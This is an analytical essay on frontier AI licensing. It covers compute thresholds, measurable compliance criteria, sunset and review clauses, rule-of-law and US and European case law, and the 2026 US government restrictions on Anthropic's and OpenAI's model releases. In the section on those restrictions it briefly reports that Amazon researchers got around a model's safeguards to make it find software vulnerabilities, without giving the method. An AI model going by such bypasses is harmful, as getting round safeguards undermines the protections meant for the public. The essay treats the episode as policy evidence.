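# Measurable Completion Conditions and Sunset Clauses in Frontier AI Licensing

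## What a frontier AI licence is, and what could be measured or made to expire

A frontier AI licence is official permission that the law requires before anyone develops, uses or releases a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability, and many laws identify these models by the computing power used to train them. Governments already require drug makers, airlines, banks and power companies to get this kind of permission, and detailed proposals to require it for AI date from 2023. As of December 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier models without requiring a licence, while at least two proposals from members of the US Congress would introduce one.

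Under a licensing law, a developer must wait for the authority's approval before going ahead. Under a registration law, it only has to tell the authority that it is training a large model and can carry on without approval. A disclosure duty requires it to publish information, typically a safety framework that describes the severe risks the company looks for and how it plans to deal with them. An audit has an outsider check the company's work, and liability makes the company pay after someone has been hurt. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper that set out the licensing option at length, said that a licence is meant to prevent non-compliance, whereas a supervisory authority penalises it afterwards.

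People use the word "licence" loosely. The examples in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) make clear that Smith means permission an authority can withhold. But he describes a system in which developers register with a government body that then requires certain practices of them, which sounds like registration with added duties.

### One model's passage through a licensing regime

Suppose a company plans to train a model called Heron in an imaginary country whose licensing statute takes its rules from real proposals.

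The company first has to find out whether the statute applies. The coverage threshold is the test that decides which models or developers a law applies to, usually by the number of arithmetic operations done in training. An operation is one elementary calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Most US texts set the threshold at 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and the EU AI Act sets its main threshold at 10^25, a tenth as many. Both figures are totals for the whole of training, but the common abbreviation, FLOPs, is easily mistaken for a speed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's survey of frontier AI law up to June 2026, defines it as operations per second. A machine that performed 10^18 operations every second would need about 116 days to reach 10^25 and more than three years to reach 10^26.

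Legislators have good reasons to use training compute because, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out, a developer can estimate it before training starts, others can verify the figure, and capability tends to rise with it. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less compute. Amendments to California's S.B. 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, tried in two ways to keep a fixed compute threshold from going out of date. The May 2024 version also covered models likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained above 10^26 operations, so its reach would have grown as algorithms improved. The final version dropped that test and added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million, so its reach would have shrunk as computing became cheaper.

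Heron's planned training run exceeds the threshold, so the company applies for a licence. When it must apply depends on which activity the statute licenses. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing deployment was closer to existing practice, since drug companies also need approval before they sell. They also made a case for licensing development, because thieves can steal a model before its release, companies use models internally, and some models never reach the public. Their precedents were the special certificate that the United States requires for experimental aircraft and its registration scheme for people who hold dangerous pathogens. Smith would also license the data centre where a model is trained. In his example, Microsoft holds a licence for the data centre, OpenAI obtains one to train a model there, and OpenAI then applies for another before customers can use the model.

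The company submits evidence with its application. Some of it will come from capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, often used to judge whether it could cause severe harm, for instance by helping an amateur make a biological weapon. The company may also submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The authority need not examine all this itself. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, proposes independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that the government would license to assess developers' risk management. The term already appears among the definitions in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, which summarizes the bill's June 2026 forerunner.

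The authority then compares the evidence with the compliance criterion, which is what a developer must show before it may proceed. The criterion can be a rule, which fixes the required conduct in advance, or a standard, whose content officials and courts settle when they apply it. For example, "Heron must refuse at least 99 of these 100 requests" would be a rule, while Smith's suggestion that a developer demonstrate that its model "would behave in a safe manner" is a standard. The choice affects foreseeability, the requirement that people can tell from published law, with advice if needed, how they must act. Heron's maker can check its own test results against the rule the day before applying. Under the standard, it has to predict an official's judgement, although published guidance and past decisions could make this easier.

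If the authority grants a licence, it will probably attach conditions. Smith lists protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) against theft, continued testing, and monitoring of users' inputs and the model's outputs. The holder can also lose the licence. Under Anderljung and colleagues' scheme, it keeps the licence only while it can demonstrate compliance. A newer scheme, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), would require companies to seek reapproval every 10 years.

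### Five provisions that people confuse

The coverage threshold determines whether Heron needs a licence, and the compliance criterion determines whether it gets one. Treating 10^26 operations as a danger line confuses the two, because harmless models may fall just above the threshold and harmful ones just below it. Safety work also cannot bring Heron back under the threshold.

Compliance criteria are one kind of completion condition, a stated test that, once met, discharges an obligation or ends a restriction. Another kind, the lifting condition, states what must be true for a general restriction, such as a pause, ban or emergency order, to end. For example, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their own bill, says the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has established clear rules and processes for reviewing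 models. The pause would continue even if Heron's maker proved its model perfectly safe, because the condition concerns the government's readiness. Once the regulator was ready, the general pause would end and each developer would have to meet its own compliance criterion.

A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it, whether or not safety has improved. This is easy to confuse with the expiry of a licence. If a company failed to renew its charter under Jayapal's scheme, it would lose its right to operate, but the charter requirement would still bind everyone else. If a sunset clause took effect, the requirement itself would end, and Heron's maker could continue operating without a charter.

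A review clause requires someone to re-examine a law or threshold by a set date while it stays in force. If the legislature ignores that date, the law continues unchanged, including any outdated compute figure, whereas a law with a sunset clause expires unless the legislature acts.

### From the proposals of 2023 to the bills of 2026

Anderljung and 23 colleagues, several of them employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate. They said that requiring licences for the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They also worried that premature rules would become hard to change, that industry would gain influence over an agency that lacked expertise, and that regulation could entrench the largest firms. In the same year, Senators Richard Blumenthal and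 Josh Hawley proposed a bipartisan framework that included licences for advanced models, and OpenAI, according to CSIS, openly advocated licensing.

Narrower Senate bills followed. S. 5616, from the 2023 to 2025 Congress, would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, according to the text on GovInfo. S. 2938 of 2025 would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced system without complying with a federal evaluation programme in the Energy Department, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day, according to the text on Congress.wiki. That is close to a licence, though how close depends on whether a developer must pass the evaluation or only undergo it. Congress has enacted neither bill.

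The measures that did become law were milder. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models above 10^25 operations to evaluate those models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail. Models above the threshold are presumed to fall under these duties, and the Commission can also designate models below it. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, centre on published safety frameworks and incident reports. According to CSIS, they cover models above 10^26 operations from developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million, and leave outside audits optional. Illinois's S.B. 315 makes third-party evaluation compulsory, but this still falls some way short of requiring an official's consent. CSIS concludes that the most burdensome state proposals failed, while those that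 mirrored industry practice passed.

The European threshold is a tenth of the American one. CSIS, using May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI, counts three models above 10^26 operations and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. By these figures, the European threshold covers about six times as many models as the American one, though they are third-party estimates and will soon be out of date.

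Under a de facto licence, developers wait for government approval even though there is no licensing statute. The US release decisions of 2026 raised the possibility of such an arrangement.

Among the pending federal proposals, the Sanders-Casar bill is the clearest case of licensing. Companies would need authorization to develop or distribute the models it covers, and further approval before deployment, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Accounts of its coverage differ. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports a trigger of 10^25 operations, whereas Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, stresses that the head of the new department could redefine "advanced" AI as the technology changed. Both can be right if the number is only a starting point. Jayapal's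 charter would license the company and also require approval for its high-risk systems; firms worth $1 billion or more would need the consent of Congress. Her proposal is a framework, not yet a bill, and it still lacks a workable coverage threshold because it does not define "AI company".

Other proposals would leave developers free to proceed until somebody stops them:

- Senate negotiators have a draft with a duty of care for AI firms and a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
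- The FRONTIER Act would require audits, incident reports and continuing safety assessments, and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) sets out.
- The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies keep the ability to shut their systems down and let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives its coverage tests as more than $100 million in training compute and, for operators offering a system to others, at least $500 million earned from it in the previous year.
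- Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated a draft under which the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before it could halt a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

The proposals differ in who must act first. Under a licence, the developer must satisfy the government, whereas a blocking power requires the government to intervene. Under Anthropic's draft, the government must also win in court.

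Several of these texts also address preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from adding obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, published an outline on 19 November that would displace only the less protective state laws.

### What the November 2026 elections changed

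Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill faced long odds in a Republican Congress when they announced it in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). In November the Democrats won both chambers, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). From January 2027 they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach a vote. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation.

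The elections have made Congress much more likely to debate licensing, but perhaps only slightly more likely to enact it. President Donald Trump, who has resisted calls for greater federal oversight, could veto a bill, and neither majority reaches the two-thirds needed to override him. The 56 senators also fall short of the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster, and it is unclear how many moderate Democrats would vote for permits.

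The word "licence" leaves two questions open for anyone drafting a frontier AI licensing statute. Should the conditions be measurable, so that a developer, an official and a judge could each check whether a model has qualified or a pause should end? And should the regime lapse on a set date unless the legislature renews it, stay in force but be reviewed by a set date, or continue until it is repealed?

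## What the rule of law requires of a licence

The rule of law is the ideal that officials should exercise power under established public rules and answer to the law for how they use it. It supplies a direct argument for measurable licensing conditions:

1. Developers must be able to foresee what a licensing law requires of them.
2. A licence without measurable criteria prevents them from foreseeing it.
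3. Therefore, the criteria for a licence must be measurable.

A criterion is measurable here if a developer, an official and a judge would each get the same result from applying the stated test to the same model. The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Philosophers and courts widely accept the first premise, usually in a mild form. The second is much harder to defend, and the best evidence about it comes from old disputes over liquor stores, parades and films.

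### Law as a guide to conduct

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller listed eight requirements for governing people through rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) summarizes them: rules should be general, public, prospective (announced before the conduct they govern), coherent, clear, stable and practicable, and officials should follow the rules they have declared. Fuller thought that judging people by secret or retroactive rules showed indifference to their powers of self-determination.

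A company does not have dignity in quite this sense, so the case for protecting a developer rests more on its need to plan. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that government should follow rules announced in advance, so that people could foresee "with fair certainty" how it would use its coercive powers and plan accordingly. He blamed vague formulas in legislation for the decline of the rule of law.

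The philosopher Joseph Raz also thought that law had to be capable of guiding people, but he compared this virtue to the sharpness of a knife, which serves both good and bad purposes. A perfectly foreseeable licence could still let dangerous models through. In a passage quoted in Double Aspect's *Administrative Law's Virtues and Vices* (2018), Raz gave "a licensing authority granting a licence under certain conditions" as an example of an official making particular legal orders, and said that open, stable, clear and general rules should guide such orders.

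None of the three required numbers, and a numerical criterion can violate most of the principles on Fuller's list. Suppose the authority refuses a licence to Heron, the imaginary model from the previous section, because it scored 62 on a hazard test and the limit was 60. If the authority kept the limit secret, the criterion was precise but not public. If it lowered the limit after Heron's training, the criterion was retroactive. A rule that Heron must never give a harmful answer would be measurable in principle but impossible to obey.

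Fuller doubted that his requirements suited every task of government. He distinguished law from managerial direction, and he thought agencies awarding airline routes and television channels could not do that work well through court-like procedures, because they had to choose among qualified rivals for something scarce. Frontier licences need not be scarce. The authority can approve Heron and still approve a competitor's model the next day, so Fuller's exception does little to justify bargaining with each developer in private.

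### The European tests

In 1972, an English court barred The Sunday Times from publishing an article about thalidomide, a drug that had caused severe birth defects, while families were still pursuing claims against its seller. The newspaper argued that the law of contempt of court was too uncertain to justify the ban, because the European Convention on Human Rights requires restrictions on speech to be "prescribed by law".

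In *Sunday Times v. the United Kingdom* (1979), the European Court of Human Rights drew two requirements from the phrase "prescribed by law". The law must be accessible enough for citizens to get an adequate indication of the rules that apply to their case. It must also be precise enough for them to regulate their conduct, which means being able to foresee the possible consequences of an action, with appropriate advice if necessary, "to a degree that is reasonable in the circumstances".

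The Court added that absolute certainty is unattainable and that pursuing it can make law too rigid to keep pace with change. It found the contempt rules foreseeable enough, even though the senior British judges had relied on different principles and an official committee had said that the litigation illustrated the law's uncertainty. The newspaper still won, because a narrow majority thought the ban unnecessary in a democratic society. Evrigenis (1979), in *The Sunday Times v. the United Kingdom (No. 1)*, voted with that majority but thought the ban also failed the "prescribed by law" test. His disagreement gives some idea of how much uncertainty the other judges would tolerate.

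They were less tolerant of secrecy. In *Silver and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a case about prisoners' letters, they applied the same two requirements to a mixture of published and unpublished rules. The Prison Act and the Prison Rules were accessible, but the authorities had not published the more detailed Orders and Instructions. An internal checklist for approving frontier models would have the same defect, even if its entries were exact.

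In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), the Court said that foreseeability depends partly on the number and status of the people a law addresses, and that professionals can be expected to take special care in assessing the risks of their work. A dozen AI companies with large legal departments would therefore get less sympathy than a newsagent if they complained that a rule was unclear.

EU law has its own principle of legal certainty, which requires rules to be clear and precise and their application foreseeable, particularly where they impose financial burdens. In *Analir* (2001), a case about ferry services to Spanish islands, the EU's Court of Justice held that a national scheme of prior authorization must rest on objective, non-discriminatory criteria that companies know in advance. The Court did not require those criteria to be numerical. In *Smits and Peerbooms*, decided the same year, Dutch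 health insurers would authorize hospital treatment abroad only if the treatment was "normal" in professional circles. The Court accepted this criterion provided that the insurers judged treatments by what international medical science had sufficiently tried and tested, instead of favouring Dutch practice. Both cases concerned national restrictions on trade in services between member states, so they would inform a challenge to an EU-wide AI licence but not settle it.

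### The American tests

The US Constitution forbids the government from depriving anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. Under the vagueness doctrine, courts refuse to enforce laws that are too unclear to meet this requirement. *Vagueness as Impossibility* (Mannheimer, 2019) describes the Supreme Court's two reasons for the doctrine: vague criminal statutes fail to give ordinary people fair notice, and they hand legislative authority to others in the criminal justice system.

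*Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972) shows how much vagueness a court may tolerate in a law. A man who had demonstrated outside an Illinois high school challenged his conviction under an ordinance against noise that disturbs classes. The Supreme Court said that a law must give a person of ordinary intelligence a reasonable opportunity to know what it prohibits, and must give officials explicit standards. It still upheld the ordinance, noting that "we can never expect mathematical certainty from our language".

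An agency may be unable to punish someone for breaking a rule if it gave no fair notice of what the rule meant, even if its reading of the rule is correct. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the broadcasting regulator had tightened its policy on isolated swear words and brief nudity, then applied the new policy to programmes that had already aired. The Supreme Court set aside the agency's orders for lack of fair notice, without ruling on whether "indecency" was too vague a standard. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court accepted the environmental agency's reading of its own rules on toxic waste but threw out a $25,000 fine because the company could not have identified that reading with "ascertainable certainty" from the regulations and the agency's other public statements.

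These doctrines mainly protect people from punishment. A refused applicant has usually lost an opportunity rather than been punished, and is more likely to ask a court to review the refusal for arbitrariness. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, federal courts set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court explained in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) that an agency must examine the relevant data and rationally connect its findings to its decision. A judge could overturn a refusal that ignored Heron's test results even if the statute said only that models must be "safe".

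### The liquor cases

Lola Hornsby applied to run a liquor store in Atlanta. She said she met every published requirement for character and location, and that the mayor and aldermen refused her a licence without giving a reason. She also alleged a custom of "ward courtesy", under which nobody got a licence without the approval of one or both of the ward's aldermen. The trial court dismissed her case as a political question.

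In *Hornsby v. Allen* (1964), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived a lawsuit by an applicant whom Atlanta had refused a liquor licence. The court treated writing licensing standards as legislation and deciding whether a particular applicant meets them as adjudication. When adjudicating, the authority must act somewhat like a court. It has to let the applicant hear and challenge the opposing evidence, base its findings on the evidence presented, and treat her as it treated earlier successful applicants. If too many people qualify, the city may raise its standards or cap the number of licences. When Atlanta asked the court to reconsider, it added that the city could even choose among equally qualified applicants by lot.

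Atlanta argued that liquor was dangerous and that a licence to sell it was a mere privilege. The judges replied that the danger might justify a ban or strict limits, but not arbitrary decisions. They thought the risk of abuse was unusually high in the liquor trade because large profits and tight government limits together tempted people towards corruption, and a frontier licence would combine the same two features.

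The appeals court sent the case back and told the trial judge to intervene if the city had no "ascertainable standards" by which an applicant "can intelligently seek to qualify for a license". The ruling supports measurable criteria less strongly than it seems to, given what the same court accepted four years later.

The Fifth Circuit's *Atlanta Bowling Center, Inc. v. Allen* (1968) concerned the Boom Boom Room, a nightclub planned for a bowling alley that teenagers frequented. The applicant met the city's requirements, such as those on seating capacity and character. The aldermen still refused a licence for five reasons, including that the club would transform a family recreation centre and that the location attracted minors. None of these reasons appeared in the ordinance, which required the aldermen to consider the "public interest and welfare", including traffic, the character of the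 neighbourhood and nearby property values.

The court admitted that the ordinance was imprecise but found it good enough. It thought the applicant should reasonably have anticipated such concerns. The city had pointed out that no ordinance could list every unsuitable place for a bar, and that its own didn't mention churches or schools.

Other decisions draw a similar line. The Fifth Circuit's *Barnes v. Merritt* (1967) let a claim proceed because the applicant alleged that there were no standards at all. *Crews v. Undercofler* distinguished Hornsby's case because a standard did exist. Some judges have expected more. *Baker-Chaput v. Cammett*, a New Hampshire welfare case that cites the Fifth Circuit's *Block v. Thompson* (1973) for comparison, describes "written, objective, and ascertainable standards" as an elementary part of due process. But even a written, objective standard needn't contain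 a number.

A frontier developer might not get as much protection as Hornsby did. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Supreme Court held that a person has a property interest in a government benefit only if they have a legitimate claim of entitlement to it. The more discretion a licensing statute gives the authority, the weaker the applicant's claim becomes. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis of ways to restrict dangerous AI, considers the due process risk to an AI approval scheme negligible, but advises regulators to define what entitlement a developer has and when it begins. A statute saying that the authority "shall" license any model that meets the criteria would probably create an entitlement, while one saying that it "may" do so might not.

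The majority in Hornsby's case said that if the city had no proper standards, the trial judge must stop it from denying licences until it adopted some. Judge Jones, dissenting, feared a flood of applications that the city could not refuse, and would have preferred to stop the city from issuing licences. A few months of extra liquor stores would have done Atlanta little harm, but an order forbidding refusals of frontier licences would suspend the whole regime even if a developer was waiting to release a dangerous model. Congress could reduce this risk by specifying what happens to pending applications if a court strikes down the criteria.

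### Licences that restrain speech

American courts require much more definite standards where a licence restrains speech. In *Gelling v. Texas* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a man who had shown a film after the censors of Marshall, Texas, refused him a licence. The city's ordinance let them refuse any film they thought "prejudicial to the best interests" of its people. Justice Frankfurter wrote separately that the ordinance offended due process.

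The rule's usual wording comes from *Shuttlesworth v. City of Birmingham* (1969). The Reverend Fred Shuttlesworth was convicted of helping to lead a civil rights march in Alabama without a parade permit. The ordinance told the city commission to grant permits unless the public "welfare, peace, safety, health, decency, good order, morals or convenience" required otherwise. This standard was hardly vaguer than the one in the ordinance that had kept the Boom Boom Room closed in 1968. The Supreme Court reversed Shuttlesworth's conviction, holding that a licence for speech needs "narrow, objective, and definite standards to guide the licensing authority".

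Even a licensing scheme with definite standards may need procedural safeguards. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Maryland without submitting it to the state censors, who agreed that they would have approved it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a censor must, within a brief specified period, either license a film or go to court to stop it. The censor also bears the burden of proof, and the court must rule promptly.

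For Heron, these rules would shift the licence's burden of proof from the maker to the government, which would have to prove its case to a judge, much as Anthropic's draft bill proposes.

Later cases narrowed *Freedman*. Chicago required permits for large gatherings in its parks and could refuse one for any of thirteen reasons, including an unreasonable danger to health or safety. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a unanimous Supreme Court upheld the scheme. The Court held that *Freedman*'s procedures did not apply because the permit rule did not concern what anyone said, and it found the grounds for refusal reasonably specific and objective. In *City of Littleton v. Z.J. Gifts* (2004), the Court accepted ordinary judicial review for an adult bookshop's licence because the licence depended on fairly objective criteria unrelated to the content of the books.

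*Thomas* counts against the second premise. If "unreasonable danger to health or safety" is definite enough for a political rally permit, a similar standard could be definite enough for a model licence, provided the authority is not judging the model's message. A developer would argue that the authority is judging the message, since refusing Heron a licence because it explains how to culture a pathogen looks like an objection to what Heron says. The government would say it objects to what Heron enables people to do.

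### Is releasing a model speech?

The answer may depend on which part of a model the licence restricts. Mark and Scher start from the encryption cases of the 1990s, in which Daniel Bernstein challenged the US government's requirement that he get a licence to export Snuffle, an encryption program he had written as an academic project. A trial judge and then an appeals panel treated its source code, the version that programmers write and read, as protected speech. The panel called its holding narrow, and its opinion lost its force when the full court agreed to rehear the case. Two other appeals courts, in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) and *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), found that code can be both expressive and functional. Courts can therefore consider what code does in deciding how far the government may regulate it.

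Mark and Scher infer from these cases that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write in readable languages and discuss with each other. They think it probably does not protect weights, since nobody debates trillions of parameters one by one and the numbers serve as instructions for a machine. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose architecture may be expressive while its elevator shafts are not. But they acknowledge the objection that a language model's function is to produce language, so its working parts are harder to separate from its expression than an elevator shaft is from a façade.

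The developers' better argument may concern outputs. People use models to write, and the First Amendment protects listeners as well as speakers, which is why the Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that a person creates with a model as that person's speech, but not to recognize the model as a speaker. Even so, refusing to license Heron would deny people one tool for writing without forbidding them to publish anything. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined, early in the case, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

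Mark and Scher think courts would probably uphold a licensing scheme for releasing models even if the First Amendment applied. They are less confident about classifying AI research as secret, because courts presume that direct bans on publication are unconstitutional. Courts could therefore treat offering a model through a company's own service, posting its weights online and publishing the method behind it differently from one another. Since the First Amendment question remains open, a cautious drafter would write criteria definite enough to satisfy *Shuttlesworth*. Doing so would sacrifice little, whereas accepting *Freedman*'s burden of proof would mean giving up licensing in its usual sense.

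### Does foreseeability require measurement?

The first premise still holds if it requires only reasonable foreseeability. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court tolerated more vagueness in economic regulation, partly because businesses can consult the law in advance and ask the authorities to clarify it. A licence reduces the problem of vagueness because the applicant gets an answer before it acts, but that answer can come late. Under a statute that licenses only deployment, Heron's maker could spend more than $100 million on training before it learned whether anyone could use the model, so it needs to foresee the criteria when it invests.

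The second premise is false as a general claim. Waldron (2011), in *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action*, discusses a 1917 Ohio case about a law requiring drivers to keep to a reasonable speed. He argues that such a law still guides conduct by requiring drivers to work out what is appropriate in varying circumstances, and that this respects their capacity to reason as much as a numerical limit does. Endicott (1999), in *The impossibility of the rule of law*, denies that vague laws necessarily fall short of the rule of law. In his view, communities fall short when officials are unfaithful to the law or lawmakers don't pursue the ideal.

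Institutions can also make a vague standard more predictable. Waldron has proposed adding procedural requirements to Fuller's eight principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a typical set, including an impartial hearing, legal representation, a chance to challenge the evidence, and reasons for the decision. With these procedures, along with publication, consistency and a right of appeal, a qualitative standard can give developers a good deal of guidance.

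Suppose the law prohibits Heron from giving an amateur meaningful help in making a biological weapon. The authority has published guidance on the evidence it expects, along with reasoned decisions on ten earlier models. Heron's maker can compare its results with those decisions and predict fairly well whether the authority will find that Heron complies. It would be harder to predict the outcome if the law instead required Heron to refuse 99 of 100 requests, and the authority chose those requests in secret and changed them every month.

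I would be cautious about how far this reply goes, though, because it borrows from settled areas of life.

Police officers also drive, and they mostly agree with other drivers on what is reckless in fog. According to Waldron's *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law*, the difficulty with words such as "reasonable" and "excessive" is that the people who must apply them to their own conduct may judge differently from the officials who enforce them. Shiffrin (2010) likewise grants that standards may make it harder to predict what conduct is permissible.

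Frontier AI has little shared experience of this kind. Smith wrote in 2024 that the science of evaluating models was in its infancy and that leading developers were still discovering safety problems after training. The first applicants under a qualitative standard would have no earlier decisions to consult, and rulings on one generation of models might be of little use in judging the next. The second premise therefore has some force in a regime's early years, when a developer could learn more from a number than from the word "safe" and a few pages of guidance. The number could still be wrong, however, and replacing it could be slow, since Mark and Scher warn that agency rulemaking may not keep up with AI progress.

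The rule-of-law argument does not prove that every licensing criterion must be measurable, but it does bar officials from deciding by secret criteria. If in practice they refuse any model that scores above 60 on a hazard test, they should publish the limit and the method, though they can keep the questions secret, as examiners do. When they change the limit, they should also allow a transition period for models already in training.

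A legislature that prefers a qualitative standard should name the harms it wants to prevent, rather than just write "safe" into a statute, and say how confident the authority must be that a model will not cause them. It should also require guidance before the first application, and written reasons and an appeal after each refusal. Developers could then plan around the standard even if nobody can reduce it to a score. The US release decisions of 2026 raised the possibility of an approval process with no published criteria, which would prevent such planning.

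## Approval without published criteria: the US release decisions of 2026

In June 2026, the US government twice decided who could use a new frontier model. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June after the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to them, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected customers on 26 June because officials asked it to. Congress had passed no law requiring a licence to release a model, and President Trump had disclaimed any such requirement in an executive order signed ten days before the first intervention.

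### Executive Order 14409

The order arose from Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. Trump called off a signing ceremony in May, reportedly after technology executives objected, and signed a narrower version on 2 June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

In section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model qualifies. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body.

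The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model still in development was covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "trusted partners", and help select those partners. The public could wait longer than 30 days because the partners would get the model first.

This benchmark sets the threshold for which models are covered. Section 3 contains no compliance criterion, so even if the whole benchmark were published, a developer whose model is covered still wouldn't know what the government needs to see to be satisfied with a release.

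Trump added that nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer applies only to that section. Elsewhere the order preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and it gives nobody a right to enforce its terms in court. The Commerce Department could therefore impose a licence requirement under export law without breaching the order.

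### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organizations for defensive security work.

Anthropic received a letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June forbidding it to give foreign nationals, including those it employed, access to two models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

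Export officials often send private letters telling a company that a particular transaction needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) gives the example of semiconductor equipment bound for China, and calls a letter covering every foreign national in the world unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies that letter's two legal grounds as a power over emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and a regulation on items that might reach hostile military intelligence services.

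Press accounts differ on whether Lutnick justified the restrictions in his letter to Anthropic. He gave no basis for them, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026) relays a Reuters report that he cited possible use by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Both accounts can be right if he named the danger but gave no evidence for it.

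The evidence seems to have come from Amazon, whose researchers had got around Fable's safeguards and made it find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic at first called the findings minor. It later added in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but said that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could do the same. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem. The government has published no technical assessment, so outsiders have to judge the dispute largely from the account of the company under restriction.

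Lutnick lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June, he let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organizations use Mythos, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models. According to DW, citing a copy seen by Reuters, his letter said Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. He could restore the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

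Anthropic had also trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless requests. According to the company, government testers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. A 99% block rate would have been a good measurable condition for lifting the restrictions, but nobody announced it as one. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Asked in September whether he trusted Anthropic's chief executive, Lutnick replied, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side," according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

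### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead, it began with a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

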